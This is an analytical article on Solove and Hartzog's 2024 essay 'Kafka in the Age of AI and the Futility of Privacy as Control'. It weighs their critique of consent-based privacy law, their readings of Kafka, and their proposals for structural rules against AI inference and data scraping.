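# Solove and Hartzog's "Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control"

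## The essay and the two models of privacy law it compares

*Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* is a 2024 essay on privacy law by the American legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog. Information privacy law governs how companies and governments collect, use and disclose data about people. Most such laws, in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, give individuals rights and choices and leave them to manage their own data. Solove and Hartzog argue that this approach has failed, that it would fail even if companies behaved better, and that the law should limit what organisations do with data regardless of what individuals choose. They draw much of the argument from Franz Kafka (1883–1924), the Prague writer whose characters are often harmed by authorities they neither understand nor resist.

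Solove teaches at George Washington University and Hartzog at Boston University. In his *Foreword* to the journal issue, Hartzog calls Solove his mentor and credits him with the idea for the symposium behind the essay, which looked back over the thirty-odd years since the internet came into wide use. Solove announced on his blog that the symposium would take place on 3 November 2023 and that he and Hartzog were writing the introduction. The Boston University Law Review published the symposium in June 2024 as *Information Privacy Law at the Crossroads*, with the essay first, at page 1021 of volume 104. As an introduction of about twenty pages, the essay is brief, and it supports many of its legal claims with a footnote to a longer work by Solove or Hartzog.

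### Kafka in Solove's earlier work

Kafka's novel *The Trial* (1925) begins when Josef K. finds officials in his rooms one morning. They tell him he is under arrest but do not know why, and they leave without taking him anywhere. A secretive court has a dossier on him that he is not allowed to see. When he is told of an interrogation on a Sunday, he hurries to get there by nine, although nobody has set an hour. Afterwards the court seems to forget him, but he cannot stop pursuing the case. He seeks help from lawyers, a priest and a painter of judges' portraits, who explains that the file circulates endlessly between higher and lower courts and that any judge may one day pick it up and reopen the case. K. still has not learned the charge when two men come for him one evening and kill him.

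In *Privacy and Power*, Solove (2001) proposed that this novel replace Big Brother, the all-seeing state of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, as the image judges, politicians and journalists used when they discussed computer databases. Big Brother watches people to make them conform. Solove thought this image suited police searches and wiretaps but fit marketers' databases poorly. A company that records purchases wants to study people's differences and profit from them, not suppress them. Computers do most of the processing, usually without anyone looking, and most of the data, such as marital status, hobbies or occupation, would embarrass nobody. Anyone who thinks of privacy as protection from prying eyes will therefore struggle to say what is wrong with such a database.

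Kafka helps describe the harm done when an indifferent organisation makes decisions about a person from a file, and the person has no say in what goes into the file or what happens to it. Nobody has to intend this harm. Solove gives the example of someone arrested for civil disobedience in the 1960s. The database lists the arrest under a label such as disorderly conduct, as it would a vandal's, and a decision about a job or a licence may depend on that entry.

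Three years later, Solove (2004) expanded the argument into a book, *The Digital Person*, where he contrasted two models, as the essay would later do. Under the "invasion conception", a privacy violation is a discrete wrong by an identifiable wrongdoer against a particular victim, who can then sue. His standard case is a newspaper that prints a nude photograph of someone without consent. The contrasting model, "architecture", consists of rules that shape in advance how institutions handle data, so that fewer harms arise. He wanted the law to treat companies that hold personal data as fiduciaries, with duties like those of a doctor or a trustee, and a federal agency to police them. But he also wanted people to take part in decisions about their data, which was a natural remedy if the problem was that they had no meaningful part in them. In both works he rejected opt-out systems, in which a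 company may use data until the person objects, and asked for opt-in systems, in which it must get consent first.

In the 2024 essay, Solove and Hartzog still hold that powerlessness is the problem, but they reject empowerment as the remedy. They now argue that Kafka also shows why it will fail, because his characters submit to authority when nobody forces them to, and people who are given control over their data will likewise hand it back. Solove had noticed K.'s eagerness in 2001 and called it ironic that K. should be the one to seek out the court, but he drew no lesson from it for the law. Much of the later essay's argument is based on K.'s willingness to obey.

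How far Solove has moved is open to dispute. The essay presents him and Hartzog as long-standing members of what they jokingly call the "Societal Structure Party", citing a line from *The Digital Person* about an architecture that structures power. The book does contain that line, but a few pages later Solove also calls for opt-in consent, which the essay does not mention. But the younger Solove already warned that people would sign consent forms without thinking, and he argued that they should not be able to bargain away certain rights, because these matter to the structure of society as a whole. His programme in 2001 combined consent with structural protections, and he has since lost faith in the consent half.

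### The Individual Control Model

Solove and Hartzog call the dominant approach the Individual Control Model and trace it above all to Alan Westin, who in 1967 defined privacy as people's claim to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. The definition is highly intuitive. Hartzog told Justin Hendrix in *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (2024) that he begins his privacy course by asking students what privacy is, and that control over personal information is by far the most popular answer.

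The idea entered policy through a committee that advised the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare on computerised records. EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, a page by an American privacy advocacy group, dates the committee's report to July 1973. The report set out five principles:

- No system of personal records may be secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how an organisation uses it.
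- They must be able to stop an organisation from reusing, without their consent, data that it obtained for another purpose.
- They must be able to correct the record.
- Any organisation that keeps such records must make sure that they are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

Legislators then built statutes around such rights. American laws generally gave people the right to know about the data that others held on them, to access it, and to correct errors. European laws added the right to have data deleted, to object to its use, and not to be subject to automated decisions. These rights work only when people exercise them. To do so, a person has to know that a company exists, suspect that it holds something wrong or unwelcome, and write to it.

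Consent is the other half of the model. Many American laws rely on notice and choice. The company posts a privacy notice, and the law treats anyone who does not opt out as having agreed. Solove and Hartzog write that people do not read the notices and that "Nobody really took notice-and-choice seriously". The European Union requires an express, affirmative act of agreement, which they call far superior. They still place it in the same model, because both strict and lax consent depend on the individual's ability to make sensible decisions about data. They also cite a manuscript by the legal scholar Michael Birnhack that defends control.

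### The Societal Structure Model

The alternative, the Societal Structure Model, rests on the view that privacy matters to society as well as to the person concerned, so the decision to trade it away should not be left to that person alone. Solove and Hartzog follow earlier scholars who held this view. Spiros Simitis wrote in 1987 that privacy disputes were no longer particular individual problems and now expressed "conflicts affecting everyone". Priscilla Regan argued in 1995 that legislators should treat privacy as a social value, Paul Schwartz in 1999 tied it to people's capacity to govern themselves in a democracy, and Julie Cohen concluded in 2013 that a structural account of why privacy matters calls for structural regulation. The model therefore puts duties and limits on organisations that hold whatever the individual has agreed to. In his conversation with Hendrix, Hartzog said that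 it does not abolish choice, but that "people should be protected no matter what they choose". He compared it to product liability law, which does not rely on shoppers consenting to dangerous goods. He also gave an example of why separate choices are not enough. A person may reasonably let an app know that they are at a certain drug store at a certain moment, but three months of such data reveal how that person lives, and reveal things about other people's lives too.

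### Where the authors place existing laws

The scholars who favoured structure say they lost the argument with legislators. Solove and Hartzog consider the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enacted in 2016, the strongest privacy law there is, and they find that it mixes structure with individual control. It imposes a good deal of structure by requiring organisations to justify their processing, minimise the data they collect and use, assess the impact of what they plan, build data protection into the design of their systems, and supervise their vendors. Yet they think individual control remains its "beating heart". The regulation permits a wide range of processing with consent, a word that the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone found in it 72 times. It also grants eight individual rights. In the abstract of *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), Solove names access,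 correction, deletion, restriction, portability, objection and freedom from automated decisions among them, and complains that lawmakers expect such rights to achieve more than they can.

The count of 72 is weak evidence, because a law that restricts consent also has to mention it. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for processing data, and the duty to minimise data applies even where the person has agreed. Cofone remarks, on the page that gives the figure, that the GDPR may place less weight on consent than any other data protection law in the world. Solove and Hartzog quote this in a footnote to show that laws elsewhere are worse, but it also counts against their account of the GDPR. Their argument is stronger when they say that individual rights take up a substantial part of companies' compliance work and of outside enforcement. That is the right sort of measure, although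 they give no figures. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on GDPR-style rights, reports that studies of how well these rights work often conflict, but that the literature on the whole stresses their limits.

Automated decisions are the essay's best example of a structural problem that the law treats with an individual remedy. A bank or an employer may use software to judge thousands of applicants, and the GDPR's main answer is to let each applicant ask for human involvement. The essay cites researchers who doubt that this improves the decisions, since people tend to defer to the software. Solove and Hartzog agree with Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who would have institutions justify their systems to regulators with real powers.

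Solove and Hartzog call much of the GDPR's structural half "barebones". They argue that its rules on impact assessments and data protection by design are not specific enough and carry too little accountability, so a company can comply in a minimal and perfunctory way. They also cite Ari Waldman's finding that compliance can become paperwork done for show. This seems right, but it is awkward for them because an impact assessment, which does not depend on anybody's consent or vigilance, is just the kind of duty that the Societal Structure Model recommends. By their own account, companies have been able to reduce it to a formality. Moving a rule from one model to the other will not make it effective unless the duty has definite content and somebody outside the company checks it.

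Solove and Hartzog are more critical of American state privacy laws than of the GDPR. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, within months of the GDPR taking effect, and Virginia, Colorado and others followed. They see these statutes as the old notice-and-choice system with a few European pieces added. California's law, for instance, lets people opt out of the sale of their data, which leaves sale as the default. They write that the GDPR has "a notable footing" in structure, while the states have "only a toe in it". In early 2024 they exempted only a few recent laws from their criticism, among them the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. In November of that year, Hartzog told Hendrix that states had begun to pass substantive rules on data minimisation, and he counted this among his reasons for optimism.

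The terms "footing" and "toe" describe degrees, so Solove and Hartzog can fairly reply that they never forced mixed laws into one model or the other. The division is sharper for single provisions, because one can ask whether each still protects an individual who does nothing. A limit on collection does, while a right of deletion requires the individual to act. Some rules still belong to both models. A ban on dark patterns, the interface tricks that steer people into agreeing, binds the company whatever its users do, but its purpose is to make their choices genuine. A right and a duty also often serve the same end, such as keeping records accurate. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023), a summary of Solove's article on rights, he would keep the individual's right of correction as an occasional backstop and place the main burden of accuracy elsewhere.

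Three of the 1973 report's five principles give the individual something to do, while the ban on secret systems and the duty of reliability bind only the record-keeper. In *The Digital Person*, Solove based his architecture on all five and summed them up as "participation and responsibility". Twenty years later, he and Hartzog cite the same report as a founding text of the Individual Control Model, quoting its language about participation but omitting the part about responsibility.

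## Why people surrender control over their data, according to the essay

Solove and Hartzog give several reasons why people do not use the control that privacy law offers them, and they move between these reasons without saying so. They argue that nobody has the time or knowledge to manage their data across all the organisations that hold it. They also argue that people would give control back even if they could manage it, and that people blame themselves when someone misuses their data. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether the task takes too much time by measuring how long privacy policies take to read, but the readiness to give control away is a claim about people, and the essay relies on Kafka to support it.

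### The work of managing one's own data

Solove calls the work that the law leaves to individuals "privacy self-management". The best-known estimate of how long this work takes dates from 2008, when Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor multiplied the time needed to read a typical privacy policy by the number of websites an American internet user visited in a year. They arrived at 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. The estimate is out of date, since few people then carried a phone full of apps, and it covered only the reading. A conscientious reader would also have had to work out what the terms meant in practice, guess how likely any harm was, and decide whether the service was worth it.

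Hartzog described the same burden to Hendrix from the user's side. Clicking "I agree" once is easy, but people face the button a thousand times and soon click just to get on with their lives. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a computer with requests until it stops working. He also criticized the quality of the choices, a problem that more free time would not solve. Nobody can call Google and ask it to track them only on Wednesdays, when they go out for pizza. Companies decide in advance which options to offer, and they offer only those they find acceptable.

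Solove and Hartzog add a comparison from their earlier book on data security. Organisations expect people to remember long, unique passwords for hundreds of accounts and recognise forged emails, then scold them when they fail.

The point about workload is the best-supported part of the essay's argument, and it doesn't depend on a dark view of human nature. A person who weighed the effort against the benefit would not spend 244 hours a year reading terms they had no power to change. But the point is weaker if a tool can reduce the work. A single phone switch that refused tracking by every app, for example, would take a few seconds to use.

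Solove and Hartzog therefore need another reason to think that control would fail even if it were easy to use. They first write that "many people might not behave" as the Individual Control Model expects, then say more firmly in the next sentence that people "will willingly cede" control to the companies that collect their data, even when doing so harms them.

### Do Kafka's characters submit willingly?

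Solove and Hartzog's main example is the parable that a priest tells Josef K. near the end of *The Trial*. A man from the country comes to the gate of the Law and spends the rest of his life waiting for permission to enter. In their summary, the doorkeeper "recommends" that he stay out but does nothing to stop him.

The doorkeeper in Kafka's *Before the Law* is more forbidding than that. He says he cannot let the man in at the moment. When the man peers through the open gate, the doorkeeper laughs and invites him to try going in "in spite of my prohibition". He then warns that he is powerful but only the lowest of the doorkeepers, and that each one further inside is more powerful than the last. Solove and Hartzog are right that nobody physically forces the man, but he has received an order and a threat, and he cannot find out whether the threat is real.

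The ending can support either view of the man. As he dies, he asks why nobody else has ever come to this gate. In the translation on the website Lawyers and Literature, the doorkeeper answers that it "was made only for you", and that he is now going to shut it. The man had an entitlement all along and never used it, which is close to what the essay says about privacy rights. But he learned of it too late, from the official who had always known. He was not indifferent, since he begged for years and gave the doorkeeper everything he owned. The doorkeeper took the bribes, explaining that he did so only to keep the man from thinking he had left something untried.

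Solove and Hartzog use the parable as evidence of willing submission, but leave out the argument about who is at fault that follows it in the novel. K. says at once that the doorkeeper deceived the man. The priest tells him not to judge so quickly and goes through other readings, including one in which the doorkeeper is the one deceived.

In *The Trial*, K. resists the court before he submits to it. The novel begins by saying that he "knew he had done nothing wrong" (David Wyllie's 2005 translation). At his first hearing, he tells a packed room that the court is a corrupt organisation that arrests innocent people, and he walks out telling the officials that they can keep their hearings. Solove and Hartzog list the signs that the court is a sham, such as its attic offices and supposed law books, and say that K. believes in it regardless. But K. notices most of these signs and complains about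 them. He submits later and by degrees, starting when he goes back the following Sunday without a summons.

In the last chapter of *The Trial*, two men lead K. away in a grip he cannot break. He stops and refuses to walk on, then decides that resistance is pointless. When a policeman seems about to intervene, K. hurries his captors past, which is as strange as anything the essay says about him. But at the quarry, where he understands that he is supposed to take the knife and kill himself, he does not, and the men have to kill him. "Willingly submits" describes part of this chapter, but it leaves out K.'s earlier defiance and the exhaustion that a year of dealing with the court might produce in anybody.

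*The Judgment* fits the essay better. A young merchant, Georg Bendemann, quarrels with his elderly father, who sentences him to death by drowning. Georg runs to the river and lets himself fall from the bridge. Nobody follows him, and his father has no way to enforce the sentence. But his father has had a hold over him all his life, and Georg's last words are about his love for his parents. It is hard to think of a company with that kind of authority over its customers.

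*In the Penal Colony* is the least suitable of the stories. Solove and Hartzog write that the officer "willingly tries out" his own execution machine, and they liken him to consumers who buy smart doorbells and wear trackers on their wrists. But the officer operates the machine, and he is the last open supporter of a system of justice under which prisoners get no trial and do not know their sentence until the needles write it on their bodies. A new commandant wants to end this system, and the officer asks a visiting explorer to speak up for the machine. The officer frees the prisoner, sets the machine to write "Be just", and takes the prisoner's place only after the explorer refuses. He believes that the condemned reach a kind of revelation before they die, but the machine falls apart and stabs him to death, and his face shows no sign of revelation.

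The officer dies for a system he believes in, so he resembles an engineer or a legislator more than a shopper. The prisoner would have served the essay's purpose better. He is in chains at the start, yet he looks so docile that one might let him run loose and whistle for him when it was time for the execution.

Two of the essay's shorter readings of Kafka suggest explanations other than human nature. The hunger artist starves because he cannot find any food he likes, and Solove and Hartzog compare him to a person facing many privacy options, none of which suits. In that comparison, the problem lies in the available options. They close the essay with *A Little Fable*, in which a mouse runs between narrowing walls towards a trap. A cat tells the mouse, "You only need to change your direction," and eats it. Solove and Hartzog hope that policymakers, unlike the mouse, will change direction in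 time. But the advice comes from the cat, and a mouse that took it would run into the cat's mouth. Since neither direction is safe, the mouse's psychology has little to do with its death.

### Robin West, Richard Posner and the use of fiction

Solove and Hartzog took this reading of Kafka from the legal scholar Robin West. West was criticizing Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leader of the movement that applies economics to law. Posner assumed that people make deals to benefit themselves, so a deal both sides agree to is presumably good for both, and the law has reason to respect it. In *Authority, Autonomy, and Choice*, West (1985) contrasted his rational bargainers with Kafka's characters, who "desire, need, and ultimately seek out authority". She argued that people do not always calculate their interests and often simply obey.

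Posner replied in the same journal in 1986. He defended the moral importance of free choice and disputed that Kafka's stories told against it in the way West supposed. Kafka invented these people, which is a difficulty for West and for Solove and Hartzog after her. A story can make a motive vivid and suggest that it is more common than economists admit, but it cannot show how common it is. Solove and Hartzog concede that Kafka exaggerates for comic effect, and say that his work has lasted because it captures truths about human nature. But books last for many reasons, and readers also still enjoy novels whose characters know their own interests and pursue them skillfully.

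West had a second argument that depends much less on psychology. She wrote that in Kafka's world, the victim, the aggressor and the community all treat consent as making an otherwise ugly situation acceptable. Consent "insulates these situations from moral criticism". She objects to the principle that whatever people agree to is therefore all right, and fiction is a good way to test a principle. If Georg's obedience does not make his father's sentence just, then agreement does not always justify an outcome, even though Georg is fictional and few sons would do as he did.

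This part of West's article is the most useful to privacy law because it concerns what a click on "accept" can excuse. Solove and Hartzog mostly use the other part, citing her for the claim that people crave authority. Only observation of real people could establish that claim.

### Evidence from real behaviour

Solove and Hartzog cite Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments as evidence that people readily submit to authority. Milgram found that many participants would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to go on. But the participants were taking direct orders from a man in a laboratory coat, and the harm fell on someone else. Obedience also dropped sharply when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. If small changes in the setting have such large effects, the setting deserves much of the attention that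 the essay gives to character.

In experiments published in 2012 as *Misplaced Confidences*, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein varied how much control participants felt they had over the release of their personal information, then measured their willingness to answer sensitive questions. People who felt more in control disclosed more. A tool meant to protect them could therefore leave them more exposed if the extra disclosure outweighed the extra protection.

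This is a serious problem for the Individual Control Model, and better evidence against it than anything in Kafka. As the title suggests, however, the participants seem to have mistaken control over who received their information for safety from what might happen to it afterwards, which is not the same as surrendering to authority. Solove and Hartzog cite the experiments to support a different idea, that having many options overwhelms people. Someone who feels overwhelmed and someone who feels safe may disclose the same facts, but they need different help. Clearer information about what happens after disclosure might correct false confidence, but it would only add to an overload.

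Researchers have long discussed a broader pattern called the "privacy paradox", in which people say in surveys that they value privacy highly but then give away sensitive information for a small discount or for nothing. In a 2016 column, the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar concluded that people do not care much about privacy, citing a study in which only 16% of respondents were willing to pay half a penny per search to keep their searches private. But people may also refuse to pay because they doubt that the company would keep its promise, or think that they should not have to buy what they are owed.

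Solove had already answered this argument in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He wrote that when people share a particular piece of data in a particular setting, they are making a decision about risk in that setting, and their general attitude to privacy can't be inferred from it. This is a good point, but it also applies to the 2024 essay, where Solove and Hartzog reject Ben-Shahar's inference from behaviour to motive and then draw their own from much the same behaviour. If clicking "accept" cannot show that someone places little value on privacy, it cannot show that they have a taste for submission either.

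Solove and Hartzog's evidence on self-blame comes from an unpublished 2023 manuscript by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen, *Privacy Notice and the Blame Game*. According to the essay, Lev-Aretz and Nielsen found that people often blame themselves when companies use their data in unexpected and unwelcome ways. Solove and Hartzog do not report how often or how strongly participants blamed themselves, or whom else they blamed, so the finding is limited evidence. In their view, people blame themselves because the law sets them a task they are bound to fail, and the failure then looks like their own fault.

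If that is right, self-blame helps to explain why the Individual Control Model survives. Companies can carry on as before, legislators can take credit for granting rights, and people who think they should have read the notice are unlikely to demand a different law. Solove and Hartzog sometimes come close to blaming people too. They criticise the technology writer Nir Eyal for telling people to take responsibility and resist their screens, yet they write that people will eat poisoned food because it is "simply too delicious". Eyal would presumably agree that people's appetite is the problem, and Solove and Hartzog differ from him mainly in thinking that nobody can be taught to resist it.

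### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The short prompt has two buttons, one to allow tracking and one to ask the app not to track. Apple bars apps from withholding service from people who refuse. The analytics firm Flurry reported early on that 96% of American users had refused.

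This result is awkward for the essay, which does not mention it. Solove and Hartzog predict that if people get opt-in rights, "companies will lure people to opt in". In this case people got that right, and hardly any of them opted in during the first weeks.

The 96% figure needs some care because analysts count refusals in different ways. iPhone users can turn off all tracking requests in the settings, so that apps never show them the prompt. A count of all users includes these people among the refusals, while a count of only those who answered a prompt leaves them out and gives a higher rate of acceptance. Rates can also vary with the selection of apps, since people may trust a weather service more or less than a game. A figure from the first weeks also cannot show what happens once companies have learned when to ask and how to make their case. The 96% is a fair sign that many people did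 not want tracking, but a poor estimate of the share who would refuse any given app today.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that people hand control back whenever they receive it. They kept it when the question was plain and refusing carried no penalty. Apple created those conditions by writing the question, applying it to every app and barring retaliation, and no user could have negotiated such terms. Supporters of the Societal Structure Model can point out that individual choice worked here because a powerful body had first imposed rules on the companies, but they would have to grant that it did work under those rules.

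### The system or human nature

Solove and Hartzog were unsure how much to blame people. Hartzog told Hendrix that while planning the article, they had an ongoing discussion about whether Kafka shows systems that set people up to fail or a deep human tendency towards self-betrayal. They settled on "maybe it's a little bit of both".

Why people surrender control affects what the law should do. If the cause is bad design, designers can fix it and regulators can require them to. Plain questions, protective defaults and a ban on manipulation would then save much of the Individual Control Model, and Apple's prompt suggests what that might look like. But if people wish to submit, no redesign will change that. Solove and Hartzog want to draw the stronger conclusion that control would fail even if companies behaved better, so they need a cause outside the interface.

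But a wish to submit would also make the laws Solove and Hartzog want harder to pass and defend. People who crave authority are unlikely to vote for legislators who restrain it. And if they truly want what the companies offer, a law that overrides their choice is more open to the charge of paternalism than one that protects them from tricks.

Hartzog gave Hendrix a more ordinary explanation, which he called the "sanitized version". People have jobs to apply for and books to borrow, and nearly all such tasks now involve digital tools. The benefits of sharing data are modest but immediate, while the harms are remote and spread over many people, so people hardly consider them in any single decision. Someone who unlocks a phone with their face does not think about getting used to face scans. Hendrix brought up people's reliance on AI chatbots despite the printed warning that they may be wrong.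 Hartzog suggested that users trust themselves to spot the errors and are glad to avoid some difficult work.

People can surrender control over their data in this way without wanting to be controlled. The gap between immediate benefits and distant harms also explains, better than Kafka does, why they could continue to do so after dark patterns were gone, since an honest interface wouldn't change that gap. Each decision is reasonable on its own, so the case for overriding these decisions has to rest on their combined effect.

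## Why AI weakens individual rights, and which rules the authors want instead

Solove and Hartzog describe how an AI system finds patterns in data about millions of people and uses them to draw a conclusion about one person. They argue that control over one's own data does not address the problem, because the conclusion comes largely from data about others.

### How inference gets around individual choices

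To infer a fact about someone, a company needs data on other people for whom it already knows that fact. Software looks for patterns in the rest of those people's data, and the company applies the patterns to everyone else. Charles Duhigg reported an example in the *New York Times* in 2012. The American retailer Target learned how pregnant women shop from customers who had told it they were expecting by signing up for its baby registry. It then gave a pregnancy score to customers who hadn't told it they were pregnant, based on purchases of things like unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins.

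An invented example shows how little one person can do about this. An online supermarket offers customers a voucher for filling in a health survey, and 100,000 accept. Of these, 10,000 (10%) say they have diabetes. But among the 2,000 respondents who regularly buy a combination of three ordinary products, 1,200 (60%) say they do. Ana, another customer, has diabetes and refuses the survey to keep her health private. She regularly buys the same three products, so the supermarket puts her chance of having diabetes at 60%.

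Suppose that Ana did fill in the survey, as one of the 1,200 respondents with diabetes, and later uses her right of deletion. The supermarket erases her answer and still has 1,199 out of 1,999, or 59.98%, so the estimate for her falls by only 0.02 percentage points. If a random half of the 2,000 deleted their answers, roughly 600 of the remaining 1,000 would have diabetes. The standard error of the estimate would grow from about 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, which is too little to matter for marketing.

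Solove and Hartzog call individual control "plainly inapposite" to such decisions. That goes slightly too far, because the supermarket also needs to know what Ana buys. If she deleted her purchase records, it would have only the general figure of 10%. But nobody has told her that these three products matter, and she would have to delete the records again after every order.

The estimate will also be wrong about many people. Of the 2,000 respondents who buy the three products, 800 do not have diabetes, and customers who shop like them get the same score as Ana. A right of correction does not help these customers, because 60% is the correct probability.

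The essay credits this argument to two other legal scholars. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Alicia Solow-Niederman described a shift from "your" data to "information that might be about you". She said people cannot tell which data to protect when seemingly irrelevant facts can be so revealing. Salomé Viljoen argued in 2021 that individual claims cannot represent population-level interests. Paul Ohm explained in a review for Jotwell that Viljoen looked beyond the vertical relationship between a user and a service and added a horizontal dimension, the effect on people outside that relationship. In the example, respondents who wanted a voucher exposed Ana.

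Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, adds a second difficulty. Many laws protect sensitive data, such as health data, more strictly than ordinary data. If grocery purchases reveal illnesses, legislators must either treat purchase records as sensitive, and soon nearly all other data too, or accept that companies can get around the stricter rules by inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data. The EU's highest court leaned towards the first option in 2022, when it ruled that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as sensitive.

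The accuracy of such inferences varies a good deal. Solove reports that researchers used Facebook likes to identify people's political party 85% of the time and their race 95% of the time. Michal Kosinski and colleagues published these figures in 2013. They measured how often their software correctly distinguished between two people, one from each group. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the 65% that Solove quotes for drug use is not much better than a guess.

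### Scraped training data

Unlike the supermarket, which asked its customers before collecting their answers, developers of large AI models often rely on scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk, without asking anyone. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages saved between 2014 and 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. The collection's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed at least 100 million.

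Résumés make up about one image in 94,000, so a developer who checked a few thousand images by hand would probably see none. The missed faces are far more common, at about one image in 130. People can remove themselves through an online tool, but first they have to suspect that they are in the collection. The makers of LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps with this one, also left removal to the people affected. When someone found their medical records in it, one of the makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

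The audit shows that control fails when data is collected, which is a separate problem from inference. One person's record can matter more here than in the supermarket. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorised, so people have good reason to want their résumés removed. But by the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and deleting a résumé from the original does not remove it from those copies or from the models that developers have already trained on them.

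A month after the essay appeared, Solove and Hartzog argued in *The Great Scrape* (2024) that scrapers treat anything public as free to take, although privacy law regularly protects information that others can already see. Hong and colleagues likewise want lawmakers to rethink the exemptions that many privacy laws make for "publicly available" information.

### The warning against AI exceptionalism

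Solove and Hartzog do not think that AI created these problems. Writers worried about "data banks" in the 1960s, and in 2004 Solove described how small pieces of data combine into a portrait of a person. The essay's remark that there is "nothing intelligent" about AI is outdated now that AI systems do advanced mathematics and programming, but the argument does not depend on it, since Ana's 60% can be calculated just by counting.

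Solove and Hartzog therefore "caution against AI exceptionalism". A law that covered only AI would still leave individuals to manage every other use of their data. In *A Regulatory Roadmap to AI and Privacy*, Solove compares passing such laws to pulling up weeds without their roots. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law*, that each field of law should deal with AI as part of its own subject because AI, like the internet, is now in everything.

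Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, objects that AI escapes rules that apply to nearly everything else. He quotes a warning by the AI company Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. He asks why the law lets a company proceed despite that risk.

The essay does not quite follow its own advice, because it praises the EU's AI Act as a milestone, and that law applies only to AI. Hartzog also told Hendrix that a difference in magnitude can be so large that the law should treat it as a difference in kind. He has facial recognition in mind, where the exception is easy to defend because police officers could always follow a suspect on foot but could not follow everybody.

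### The rules Solove and Hartzog propose

The essay describes only one of its proposed rules in any detail, the fiduciary duties that Solove had already called for in *The Digital Person*. Large organisations would be treated as "information fiduciaries" and owe a duty of loyalty, which would forbid them to act against the best interests of people who trust them. Fiduciary law already imposes such duties in relationships where one side has most of the power and information.

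This duty suits the supermarket better than Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a facial recognition tool for the police. Clearview had no dealings with the people in the photographs and never asked for their trust. The essay's wording is broad enough to cover such a company, but the duty would then need a justification other than trust.

Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger want to ban facial recognition outright. Hartzog argued to Hendrix that people get used to each new form of surveillance, so if lawmakers never draw a line, "we're on track to accept everything eventually".

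Solove also wants rules on design, which he compares to building codes. A code requires a building to withstand a hurricane but leaves the drawing to the architect. He told Hendrix in 2025 that politicians who panic at the thought of regulating design are already happy to regulate it when they ban dark patterns. He also compared design rules to the laws on milk, which sellers once mixed with formaldehyde to hide that it had gone off. The law has since made milk safe, so shoppers do not have to study pasteurisation.

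In June 2026 Solove extended the list in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Privacy + Security Academy lists as *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*. According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), a summary by the security expert Bruce Schneier, he proposed:

- rigorous data minimisation
- fiduciary duties
- liability for negligent or reckless design
- liability for algorithms that cause harm
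- review of technologies by several groups of stakeholders.

The proposal for liability is slightly at odds with Solove's earlier work, in which he criticised the law for waiting until an injured person sues. Ana could hardly sue over a score she has never heard of, so enforcing liability would depend on regulators who can inspect the supermarket's systems.

Data minimisation would help Ana sooner. If the supermarket could collect only what it needs to sell and deliver groceries, it could record her order but could not run the survey asking which customers have diabetes. Without the survey, it would have nothing to compare the purchases with, so it could not produce Ana's score, and she would not have to do anything to prevent it.

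Under this rule, the supermarket could still buy a finished model from a company that lawfully holds health data, and apply the model to the purchase records it is allowed to keep. A duty of loyalty could close part of this gap by forbidding the supermarket to sell Ana's score to an insurer.

Minimisation also has a drawback, because some of the 800 respondents who said they had no diabetes may have it without knowing, and the model could have warned them. The essay rejects Ben-Shahar's conclusion that people barely value privacy, but he also argues in a draft book that privacy rules restrict uses of data with enormous social value, and that scholars rarely study this drawback. The legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal (2024) wants the law to focus on harmful uses of data rather than on inference itself. Solove replied to Hendrix that regulation steers innovation, as it did when car makers had to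 develop safer cars. That argument works for products, but medical researchers often cannot say in advance which data they will need. Loyalty and liability for harm are themselves rules about use, so Solove and Aggarwal disagree mainly about minimisation.

When a company breaks a promise in its privacy notice, customers could in principle sue for breach of contract, though courts have said little about this in nearly forty years. In their January 2026 paper *Privacy as Contract?*, Hartzog and Solove argue that using contract law more widely would make matters worse, because contract law ignores differences in power and accepts "bogus conceptions of consent". If a notice is a contract, it also binds the customer, including to terms that nobody reads. They want consumer contract law rebuilt before anyone extends it to privacy.

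### Loyalty and paternalism

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticised the idea of information fiduciaries in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the one that directors of American companies already owe to shareholders. A company that sells targeted advertising earns more the longer people look at their screens and the more it knows about them. Khan and Pozen doubted that such a company could serve its users' interests without giving up its business, and they feared that the idea would distract from more basic reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies.

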